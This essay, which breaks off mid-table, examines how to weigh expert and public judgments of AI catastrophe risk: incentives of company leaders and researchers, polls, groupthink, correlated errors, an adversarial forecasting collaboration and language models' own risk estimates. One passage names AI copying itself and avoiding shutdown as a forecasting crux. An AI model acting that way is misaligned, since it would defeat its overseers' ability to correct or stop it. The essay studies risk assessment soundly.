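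It predicts that an implausible claim makes the person who makes it look biased. With the same numbers, suppose two readers both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the expert would warn whatever the truth. One is 10% confident that the risk is high and the other is 90% confident. After hearing the warning, the first should be about 79% confident that she would have warned whatever the truth, and the second about 57%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the sceptical reader now suspects her of bias considerably more than the worried one does. A dispute about AI risk can therefore turn into a dispute about motives without anyone learning anything new about the expert's interests.

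The sceptic would count a single doubt twice if he used the new figure of 79% to reassess the same warning, which would lower its ratio from 1.5 to about 1.15. He should use the 79% only for the expert's next statement.

### Company leaders who warn

People who distrust warnings from AI companies usually suspect one of two motives. The first is marketing. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that the product is powerful, which may attract customers and investors. The second is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. A company's leader might exaggerate a danger to get a rule that burdens smaller rivals more. If every developer had to spend $50 million on safety tests, for example, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily afford them, while a small rival might have to close.

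Company leaders also have reasons to say nothing. A warning can frighten customers and invite unwanted rules, and the public is already hostile. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). They mostly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, so warnings of catastrophe may have had little to do with their opposition. But a company that needs planning permission has no obvious reason to make itself more unpopular.

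A leader with these opposite motives is a weaker witness than a neutral expert, because the motives don't cancel out. Suppose a chief executive has a 25% chance of warning regardless of the evidence, a 25% chance of staying silent regardless, and a 50% chance of responding to the evidence as the unbiased expert does. His warning then has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, and his silence has a ratio of about 0.54. Both are weaker evidence than the neutral expert's warning or silence, but they are still informative.

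In 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's limits on its model Mythos "fear-based marketing". Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor and gains if customers think its caution is insincere, so his accusation deserves as much skepticism as the warning. The accusation also fits the facts somewhat poorly, because Anthropic was restricting access to the model as well as talking about danger. A company that only wanted publicity could have issued the warning and sold the model to everyone. Restrictions can still attract buyers by making a product seem exclusive, so the better test is whether outsiders who try the model find the dangerous abilities the company described.

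Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published an essay in September 2026 arguing for slower development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. These rivals may share an interest in a slowdown, which makes their agreement less impressive. A slowdown that binds everyone could protect all the established companies from newcomers, although it would also cost them sales. The only step in the essay that Anthropic promised to take regardless of what its rivals did was letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which is much cheaper than slowing down alone.

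Press reports of a possible Anthropic share offering gave readers another reason for suspicion, though it is not clear whether an offering would give the company a reason to issue warnings or to avoid them. Talk of AI's enormous power might raise the share price, while talk of a slowdown might lower it. American companies that sell shares to the public also have to disclose serious risks to buyers, so a leader may have legal reasons to mention a danger he would rather leave out. The timing is weak evidence about whether Amodei believes what he wrote, and he had been warning about AI for years before the reports.

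The capture charge is easier to check because it depends on what the speaker proposes. A rule that applies only to the largest developers mostly burdens the companies asking for it, while a licence that every developer must buy is hardest on small ones. But the danger may be real even if the proposal is self-serving, so a legislator can accept the warning and still reject the company's preferred rule.

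Employees have somewhat different interests from their leaders. Employees' pay, and often their shares, depend on the company's growth, so "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, seems to be testimony against interest. How much they risked by signing depended on where they worked. An employee whose chief executive holds the same opinion risks very little and may even gain favour, while one whose employer opposes any slowdown may put a career at risk, as a researcher who resigns in protest certainly does.

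### Safety researchers, critics and investors

Many AI safety researchers depend on philanthropic foundations that fund work on catastrophic risk, and their skills would be worth less if the risk turned out to be small. Many also entered the field because they were already worried. These facts make them more likely to warn of danger whatever the evidence shows. So when a safety researcher says the risk is high, a reader learns less than the researcher's expertise would suggest. But when one reports that a dangerous behaviour failed to appear in a test designed to provoke it, the finding goes against the researcher's interest and deserves full weight.

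Some safety researchers could earn far more by helping an AI company build better systems, so money alone is a poor explanation of why they took up the work. But their financial sacrifice might make them slow to change their minds, because a person who accepts lower pay for a cause has a strong reason to go on believing in it.

Academic critics of extinction warnings rarely own shares in AI companies, and readers often treat them as disinterested, but they compete with safety researchers for grants, press coverage and officials' attention. A scholar who studies algorithmic discrimination or the working conditions of data labelers may reasonably feel that talk of extinction takes attention from people whom AI is harming now. This gives the scholar a motive to play down the risk of catastrophe. That motive does not weaken the scholar's evidence about present harms, which is usually the larger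 part of the criticism, or any concession that a catastrophic risk is real.

Investors have the most obvious motive to deny the risk. Birnbaum reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among those who had put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 American elections to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. They might spend this much because they sincerely think the danger is small, but they might equally do so because they think strict rules would lose them more money than the campaign costs. Their denials therefore provide little information about the risk, while an admission from one of them that a catastrophe is likely would provide a great deal.

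Brockman's spending also makes it harder to say what OpenAI wants. Altman endorsed a slower pace in September, months after Brockman, the company's president, had paid for candidates who favour light regulation. The two men may disagree, or they may both want a slowdown that companies agree among themselves. In either case, a reader who assumes that a company has a single interest in raising the alarm overlooks the money that people at the same company spend to keep regulation light.

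### Why people distrust AI companies and still share the fear

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% must have given both answers. This suggests that people may not simply discount AI companies' warnings because they distrust the companies' leaders.

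A Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, conducted online on 13–15 September 2026, found something similar. According to The Blaze, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, takes the poll as a sign that most Americans believe the warnings of AI leaders. "Terrified" is a strong word for the 63%, most of whom chose "moderate" or "significant", and the poll doesn't show where their fear came from.

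Landymore could be right even though people distrust AI executives. Someone who thinks these executives care only about money may be more struck when they call their own product dangerous. If so, distrust makes their reassurances worthless but doesn't affect their warnings, as in the calculation for an expert with a motive for silence. This holds only if people believe the warning hurts the company, and those who consider it marketing should discount it.

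A second explanation is that distrust causes the fear, because a powerful technology is more alarming in the hands of people who seem greedy or careless. The Quinnipiac poll gives this some support, since 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. But those respondents could as easily have been thinking of criminals or foreign governments as of the owners of AI companies.

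People may also have become afraid of AI without listening to the companies. Independent scientists have warned about it, the press has covered accidents with AI agents, and films have told similar stories for decades. Or people may dislike AI in general, perhaps because it threatens jobs, and so give negative answers to any question about it, including questions about executives and about extinction.

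The totals from the Quinnipiac poll can't separate these explanations, because they are compatible with either all or none of the 24% who trust AI leaders being worried about human survival. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.39 between trust in AI companies and perceived risk from AI in a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. People who trusted the companies less tended to see more danger. This counts against the idea that fear spreads mainly because people trust the companies' leaders, but it fits the other explanations about equally well.

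In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September. So most of the change came before Amodei's essay and the other warnings of that month. But the question was about daily life, and people may have become more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm in their daily lives. The Politico poll began within days of the essay, so some of its respondents may have been reacting to the news, but only an earlier poll with the same wording could show how much the news changed the results.

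Some people may take their opinion of AI's risks from their political party. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The parties were closer in the Politico poll, where about 72% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% of each thought it almost certain. Party seems to matter more for how seriously people take AI's risks in general than for whether they expect AI to destroy humanity.

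An experiment could separate the explanations better than more polls of this kind. Researchers could measure how much people trust AI executives, then show them a warning or a reassurance attributed at random to an executive or to a professor with no ties to the industry. If an executive's warning persuades people because it goes against the executive's interests, those who distrust executives should respond to it about as much as to the professor's warning, and hardly at all to an executive's reassurance. If they respond to neither of the executive's statements but are afraid anyway, their fear probably came from somewhere else.

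### Trust and support for regulation

Trust in government is associated with more support for regulating AI, and trust in AI companies with less. Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing AI down and for banning some advanced forms of it, such as AI smarter than humans. They compared people who were alike in age, income, politics and other characteristics, as well as in the other kinds of trust. Each additional standard deviation of trust in government was associated with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down, and each additional standard deviation of trust in AI companies with 0.27 standard deviations less.

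The result for companies makes sense, since people who think a company will behave well see less need to restrain it. When Bullock and colleagues also controlled for perceived risk, trust in companies no longer predicted opposition to bans, and its link with opposition to a slowdown fell by about half. This is consistent with the idea that people who trust the companies oppose regulation largely because they think AI is safer, though a single survey can't show which belief came first.

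Trust in government had a less clear link to support for slowing AI down. Without the statistical adjustments, people who trusted the government more were no keener on slowing AI down. They also tended to trust AI companies, which lowered their support, and the positive link appeared only among people with similar trust in companies. Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government asked whether governments can regulate AI effectively. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust itself, the estimated link fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Much of the link may therefore be that people support rules they think would work.

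Large majorities want AI regulated, although the respondents trusted governments even less than AI companies (3.1 against 3.4 on a seven-point scale). In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. The word "independent" may have raised support in the Quinnipiac poll, because people who suspect AI companies of writing their own rules can still support standards the companies don't control, though Quinnipiac didn't ask who should set them.

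## Groupthink and the independence of expert opinions

Experts can all make the same mistake even when none of them gains by it, and asking more of them won't reveal it. Some sceptics say AI safety researchers have talked one another into expecting a catastrophe. Some safety researchers reply that the rest of the field has got used to not thinking about one. Each side tends to call the other's view groupthink, often using the term loosely.

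### Groupthink and other reasons for agreement

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s, drawing on American foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. In his account, groupthink occurs when members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. Their agreement then comes from pressure to conform and the exclusion of dissent rather than from the evidence. Janis listed eight symptoms, including members keeping their doubts to themselves and "mindguards" keeping unwelcome information away from the group.

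Later evidence for the theory is mixed. The symptoms are easy to find in decisions that ended badly, but some good decisions may have had them too, so such cases can't show that the symptoms caused the failure. Experiments have only partly supported the theory, and close-knit groups don't reliably decide worse than others. Sally Fuller and Ramon Aldag objected that the model is too deterministic and that laboratory tests leave out the circumstances in which real groups decide. Janis was also writing about small committees with a decision to make, so his theory fits the board of an AI company better than it fits thousands of researchers who have mostly never met.

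A research field can agree for at least three other reasons, which call for different checks.

| Reason for agreement | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | A researcher doubts that the risk is high but says nothing, for fear of losing friends | Private answers differ from public ones |
| Shared evidence | Researchers read the same test results and draw the same conclusion | Opinions change when the evidence does |
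| Deference to leaders | A student adopts a supervisor's estimate | Opinions change when the leader's does |
| Self-selection | People who already fear AI apply for jobs in AI safety | They held the opinion before they joined |

An anonymous survey gives some protection against groupthink, since respondents can admit doubts they would hide from colleagues. It doesn't protect against deference or self-selection, because a student who has adopted a teacher's view and a researcher who joined the field already worried about AI both believe what they write. Even agreement based on shared evidence can mislead, since everyone who relied on a flawed experiment will make the same mistake.

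### How much independence is worth

The classic argument for trusting the majority of a large group is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that each member has the same probability *p* of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, that *p* is above one half, and that members' mistakes are unrelated. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches 1. If *p* is 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. But if *p* is 0.4, perhaps because a common prejudice misleads everyone, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

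When experts' mistakes overlap, the majority can be less reliable than its members, even if each member is fairly good. For example, three experts might all be right on 40% of questions, while on the other 60% exactly one is right, each equally often. Each expert is then right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 40% of the time. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) examines some philosophers' claim that people who meet disagreement need not suspend judgment if most opinion is on one side, because a majority can be more reliable than its members. That defence can fail when mistakes overlap as they do in the example.

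The AI Impacts survey asks for a probability instead of a yes or no, so it needs a different calculation. Suppose that *n* people estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have the variance σ², and that *r* is the average correlation between two people's errors. The error in their mean estimate then has a variance of σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. For *m* independent people it would be σ²/*m*. Setting these equal gives the effective number of judgments, which is how many independent opinions the correlated ones are worth:

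m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The 1,580 respondents of the 2024 round count as about 10 independent opinions if *r* is 0.1, and about 48 if *r* is 0.02. A bigger survey hardly helps, because the effective number of opinions can never exceed 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.1, doubling the sample to 3,160 raises the effective number from 9.94 to 9.97.

Even a correlation of 0.1 between respondents' errors can move a survey's average by several points. Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is their own, and the correlation, *r*, is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. Differences between respondents reflect only the personal part. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the standard deviation of the 1,321 answers to the general extinction-or-disempowerment question in 2023 as 23 percentage points. With that spread,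 an *r* of 0.1 means that the whole field is typically off by about 8 points in the same direction, and an *r* of 0.02 means about 3 points. Neither would be surprising in a forecast of something that has never happened. The usual margin of error for the 2023 mean, about 1.2 points either way, does not include shared error.

The formula assumes that people's errors are equally large, that the survey takes the mean of their answers, and that there is a correct answer, such as the probability that the best available evidence supports. Nobody knows *r* for AI forecasts. To measure it, researchers would need many questions with known answers, and they have none about catastrophe. They could estimate it from forecasts about nearer events, but errors about next year's benchmark scores may be more or less correlated than errors about extinction.

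Even if the effective number of independent opinions is low, all 1,580 answers count as evidence of what researchers *think*, subject to participation bias. The low number matters only when someone uses the answers to estimate the risk itself.

A surveyor who wants a better estimate of the risk should therefore look for different kinds of people instead of more people of the same kind. If two groups were each worth 10 independent opinions, and each group's shared errors were unrelated to the other's, their average would be worth 20.

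### What a follower's opinion adds

Philosophers have argued about the extreme case, in which one person simply repeats another. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to support his claim that a guru's disciples add nothing to the guru's word. Take the worried expert whose warning has a ratio of 4, and suppose that a second expert then agrees with her. The second expert's agreement has its own ratio:

P(second agrees, given that the first warned and the risk is high) / P(second agrees, given that the first warned and the risk is low)

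A blind follower always agrees, whether the risk is high or low, so the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing. Goldman points out that the ratio is also 1 for someone who repeats the warning 80% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the risk is high or low. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

A second expert's opinion adds evidence if that expert would have been more likely to object had the first expert been wrong. This can be because the second expert ran a separate experiment, or because they heard the first expert's reasons, looked for flaws and found none. Suppose an expert who checks the reasons in this way agrees with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the first warning has a ratio of 4, the two together have a ratio of 6. A reader who starts out 10% confident that the risk is high would then be 31%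 confident after the first warning and 40% after both. Two fully independent warnings, each with a ratio of 4, would have raised the reader's confidence to 64%. A researcher who got the idea of AI catastrophe from Eliezer Yudkowsky can therefore still add evidence if they seriously tried to refute him.

A reader rarely knows how two experts came to agree. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may treat experts' opinions as independent, and so may judge a view by how many experts hold it. Goldman disagreed, since people who work in the same field very often take ideas from the same person. His position seems right for AI risk, where a few books and essays introduced many people to the subject.

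David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that judging by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that a dependent opinion is always worthless. He thinks Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. If a follower compared several gurus and is good at telling who knows the subject, his choice is evidence that the guru he chose knows it, even if he now repeats every word the guru says.

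In 2013 Jennifer Lackey argued that it is hard to say what kind of dependence makes an extra opinion worthless. Nearly all experts rely on other people's data. Most followers would stop following a leader who said something absurd, so very few people are blind followers in Goldman's sense.

In *Belief dependence*, Zach Barnett (2019) offers a more practical test, which asks whether one should have expected the experts to agree. If their agreement was certain in advance, he argues, the shared belief of two people, or of twenty, carries no more weight than one person's. This test keeps what is right in Goldman's argument without requiring the reader to trace who influenced whom. Agreement between two researchers from rival laboratories is more informative than agreement between two from the same research group, because it is harder to predict. The test is also consistent with Coady's point,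 since the careful follower's choice of guru was not predictable.

### When dissent strengthens a consensus

Agreement among experts should count for more when there are signs that they do not agree easily. Finnur Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that disagreement on some questions in a field gives outsiders a reason to trust the experts on the questions where they do agree. A group with low standards would probably have reached a consensus on the other questions too.

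Dellsén's argument depends on the condition that experts are more likely to disagree on related questions when their consensus is justified than when it is not. He says that probability theory doesn't require anyone to accept this condition, though he thinks reasonable people will. To use invented numbers, suppose that the probability of such disputes is 0.9 in a field with a justified consensus and 0.3 in a field with an unjustified one. Someone who is 50% confident that the consensus is justified should become 75% confident on learning of the disputes. The disputes also have to be in the same field, so physicists don't become more credible on physics by arguing about the existence of God.

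If this is right, experts who hide their disputes to protect their authority may be making a mistake. Dellsén cites the historian John Beatty's study of a panel of geneticists who reported in 1956 on the dangers of atomic radiation. The geneticists published the conclusions they shared but left out how much they disagreed about the uncertainties and the methods of calculation, apparently because they feared the public would trust them less.

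In *Consensus versus Unanimity* (2021), Dellsén argues that a consensus on a theory is often stronger evidence for a layperson when some experts dissent from the theory than when they are unanimous. A few dissenters at least show that people in the field can dissent. In the climate experiments, some members of the public lowered their belief as agreement approached 100%. Their suspicion may therefore be more reasonable than it looks.

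Neither argument supports a particular figure for AI risk. Dellsén's example of a consensus is a group in which 96% are at least 90% confident of the same claim, and AI researchers agree far less than that about the size of the risk. But they argue openly about dates, methods and what to do, which gives readers somewhat more reason to trust the modest claim most of them accept, that the risk is not negligible.

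Dellsén has also argued, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, that although laypeople should often defer, experts should judge the evidence for themselves. An expert's interest in being right can therefore conflict with the public's interest in hearing separate opinions. For example, a young safety researcher who adopts a wiser colleague's estimate may well become more accurate, but anyone who counts their estimates as two opinions learns less than if the young researcher had made a worse estimate alone.

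### Whether people notice a shared source

Readers could allow for all this if they noticed when reports that agree come from the same source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether they do in *The Illusion of Consensus*. The 240 American participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four positive articles, each citing a different expert, and one negative article. A second group read the same mix, but all four positive articles cited the same expert. A third group read one positive and one negative article. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would improve.

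People who read four articles citing four experts were 15 points more confident than the group that read two articles. People who read four articles citing one expert were 13 points more confident. They could pick out the experts from a list much better than chance, so they had not overlooked the names.

Yousif and colleagues then varied the design, with 240 new participants each time.

| Version | Four sources: rise in confidence | One source repeated: rise in confidence |
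|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| News articles, with participants asked to recall the sources first | 14 points | 11 points |
| News articles, among people who had said that separate sources are more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
| News articles on a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

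One innocent explanation is that readers assumed four journalists chose the same expert because he was the best, as Coady's careful follower would. The student essays are evidence against this, because students are less able to judge an economist, yet their repetition was just as persuasive. Yousif and colleagues concede that participants could still have thought the students picked the most convincing source.

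In the bear version, when only one pupil claimed to have seen the animal, four articles about it persuaded people little more than one did. So people understand that repetition isn't new evidence when the question is who saw something, but they seem to forget this when the question calls for expert judgment. Forecasts about AI are much more like forecasts about Japan's economy than like reports of a bear sighting.

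The word "illusion" may still be a little strong. In all four of the other versions, people were slightly more confident when the sources were separate, and each group was too small to detect a modest difference reliably. The 6-point gap in the fourth row comes from about 40 people in each group. When Yousif and colleagues removed the most extreme fifth of answers at each end in the recall experiment, they found that people clearly gave less weight to opinions that shared a source, though the adjustment was only partial. Repeating the experiment gave the same result. People also seem to draw sensible conclusions from a count of opinions when they know the opinions are independent, as with the votes of randomly picked jurors. Overall, people seem to allow for a shared source much less than they should on expert questions, unless the sharing is very obvious.

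Readers of news about AI risk have many chances to make this mistake. Someone who has seen "10%" in five newspapers may think that five sources agree, when all five articles report the same survey.

### Closed circles among the worried and the optimistic

The argument against treating safety researchers' opinions as independent is that the researchers have so much in common. Many depend on the same few foundations for funding, write on the same online forums and have friends in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can and often rank AI among the greatest dangers. A newcomer who doubts the danger may find it harder to get a grant or may never apply. On this view, a hundred safety researchers who call the risk high may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent experts.

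Much of this is true, but it is better evidence of self-selection and shared influence than of groupthink. People who take the risk seriously have publicly estimated it at anywhere from about 2% to over 90%, which is hard to explain if their community punishes anyone who departs from an official figure. Hinton and Bengio made their careers outside that community and became alarmed late, after decades of work on the technology, so they at least had the knowledge to look for flaws in the argument. We would also expect dense social ties if a small number of people had noticed a real danger early. The ties show that the opinions are not independent, but not which way the shared error goes or how large it is.

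But the wide range of estimates is only partial evidence against groupthink. People can argue about whether the risk is 5% or 50% and still share an unexamined premise, such as the idea that capable machines will tend to seek power. Someone who rejects that premise would probably not join the argument.

Mainstream AI researchers face a similar charge, since people who think the technology is too dangerous to build have a reason to work on something else. Goldman notes that a discipline that leaves out certain viewpoints may miss evidence that people with those views would have noticed. A field that presents its products as useful and manageable has little incentive to employ people who study how those products might cause a disaster.

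AI Impacts respondents who had hardly thought about the subject still gave a median estimate of 5%, which is evidence that the worry isn't confined to a small, closed group. But they may have repeated a number they had seen somewhere, in which case their answers weren't independent of other people's. The surveyors could ask respondents whether they had already seen a published estimate, and compare the answers of those who had with those who hadn't.

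If the two communities err in opposite directions, a reader does better to listen to both than to decide which is more biased. But their errors will cancel only if they are similar in size, and nobody has measured those errors.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views investigate their disagreement together. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

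For eight weeks in April and May, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds.

| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptics |
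|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The sceptics hardly moved. The concerned group lowered its estimates by a fifth, mainly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the concerned group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics'.

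Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments is a poor explanation for their disagreement. They also disagreed little about whether very capable AI is coming. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap largely to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Each starting point is a possible source of shared error, so 11 people who reason from the same one provide fewer than 11 independent opinions, however carefully they think.

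The groups also had trouble finding evidence that would resolve their disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Based on the participants' forecasts, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

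For both the sceptics and the concerned, another informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be a sign of conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected their peers to change their minds only in response to important new information, which would make deferring to them sensible. Either way, opinions in both groups depend partly on those of peers.

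Twenty-two people are too few to represent either side, and the institute picked them because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most. It is also not unusual for such projects to end without one side winning over the other. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers adversarial collaborations between scholars in general, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated. The forecasts date from spring 2023, and both groups may have changed their minds since.

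The definition of catastrophe may have widened the gap, because it covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It left out futures in which people survive under the control of machines. Ryan Greenblatt said in a comment on the results that his views were otherwise close to the concerned group's, but he considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

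A reader who wants to use both groups' forecasts still has to choose how to combine them. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging their log odds gives under 2%. How low the sceptics' number is barely affects the first result but strongly affects the second. Some of the sceptics thought the choice of method mattered less than it seems, and one wrote that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance.

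### Two hundred and forty-one language models

In November 2026, Kauk put the general extinction-or-disempowerment question to 241 large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers who answered the same question in 2023. Anyone who judged agreement by counting similar answers would conclude that the models, unlike the researchers, have reached something like a consensus.

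Kauk says the models' judgments are not independent. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include published expert polls, and their developers trained them in similar ways to give acceptable answers. Their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like 18% of the time. Their agreement probably reflects an average of what people have written.

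The models' answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If the models also shared an error of about 8 points, the size that an *r* of 0.1 implied for the researchers, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.73. By the effective-number formula, the 241 models would then be equivalent to between one and two independent ones. The correlation would be this high because the answers vary so little, which is also why the models' agreement looks impressive.

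More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13% at the most expensive. Kauk considers whether better models might be doing more than repeating people, because they contain more information about what such systems can do, but says that the data don't establish it. Expensive models might equally have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk. Estimates from models released from March 2026 onwards were also closer together than those from earlier models, but no higher on average, which is what one would expect if the models were trained on increasingly similar material.

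Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers withhold published estimates from the training data. Until someone runs this test, a person who asks five chatbots about the risk and gets "about 10%" from each has learned roughly as much as they would from asking one. If researchers consult language models before they answer surveys, their estimates may also move towards 10%, and the next survey would show more agreement without any more evidence.

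## Character: sincerity, prudence and willingness to bear a cost

A researcher who answers "10%" in public can lose a job, money or friends, while a language model that gives the same answer loses nothing. Listeners take such sacrifices as signs of character. Two of the traits they look for, honesty and good will, are close to the integrity and benevolence in Hendriks and colleagues' questionnaire. They also look for prudence, which is care about the harm one's own work might do, and humility, which means claiming no more certainty than the evidence supports. Humility usually goes with a readiness to admit mistakes. Listeners also expect experts to act consistently with what they say they believe.

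Honesty and consistency help a listener judge whether a speaker believes a claim, but they help less in judging whether the claim is true. Readiness to admit error is better evidence of truth, because people who correct their mistakes should have fewer left.

### Sincerity and accuracy

In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgment Day would come on 21 May. He waited for it in Times Square that evening, and nothing happened. The spending was excellent evidence that he believed the warning, but no evidence that the date was right, since a radio preacher had calculated it from the Bible. AI researchers have far better grounds for their forecasts, but their sincerity isn't further evidence that the forecasts are right.

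According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky at first believed that AI would be friendly and later came to think that it could lead to human extinction. He seems to have held both views sincerely, although they can't both be right. It is to his credit that he could abandon a view he once held, but that doesn't show that his later view is correct.

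### How Americans see AI scientists

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) measured what American adults think of scientists' character. Their questionnaire groups 13 items under credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, self-correction and benefit. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed national probability samples about climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538 people), and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716). The table gives average scores for some of the items on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher score is always more favourable.

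| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Bias in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
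| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

AI scientists scored significantly lower overall than both other groups. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to perceptions of their prudence, especially the fear that AI research causes unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored lowest in both years. But the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was slightly larger on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52), and it was only 0.11 on cutting corners. Americans seem to think AI scientists are competent and not much more careless than other scientists, but trust them less and worry more about the consequences of their work.

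A low score for AI scientists on unintended consequences may not be a judgment of their character. People who believe Geoffrey Hinton's warnings should give AI scientists a low score on that item because they trust an AI scientist. Readers therefore can't tell from the score whether the public would dismiss a warning from these researchers.

Political ideology made less difference to people's views of AI scientists than to their views of other scientists. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists the difference was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025, when ideology explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. All of these surveys preceded the public warnings of September 2026, which may have changed people's views of AI researchers or divided those views more by party.

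### What a costly act can show

An act is evidence of a belief when it requires a sacrifice that someone without the belief would not make. Economists and biologists call such an act a costly signal. Anyone can post a warning online for free, whether they are afraid or want attention. Giving up a large sum of money is stronger evidence of fear, because someone who thought the danger imaginary would usually keep the money.

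But a reader who wants to know about the risk has to take two steps, from the act to the belief and from the belief to the truth. Take an expert who would come to believe that the risk is high with probability 0.8 if it is high and 0.2 if it is low. Suppose that a believer is *k* times as likely to resign in protest as a non-believer, and that the truth affects resignations only through what people believe. The likelihood ratio of a resignation is then:

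(0.8k + 0.2) / (0.2k + 0.8)

For a reader who starts out 10% confident that the risk is high, this gives:

| How much likelier a believer is to resign (*k*) | Likelihood ratio of the resignation | Reader's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1 | 10% |
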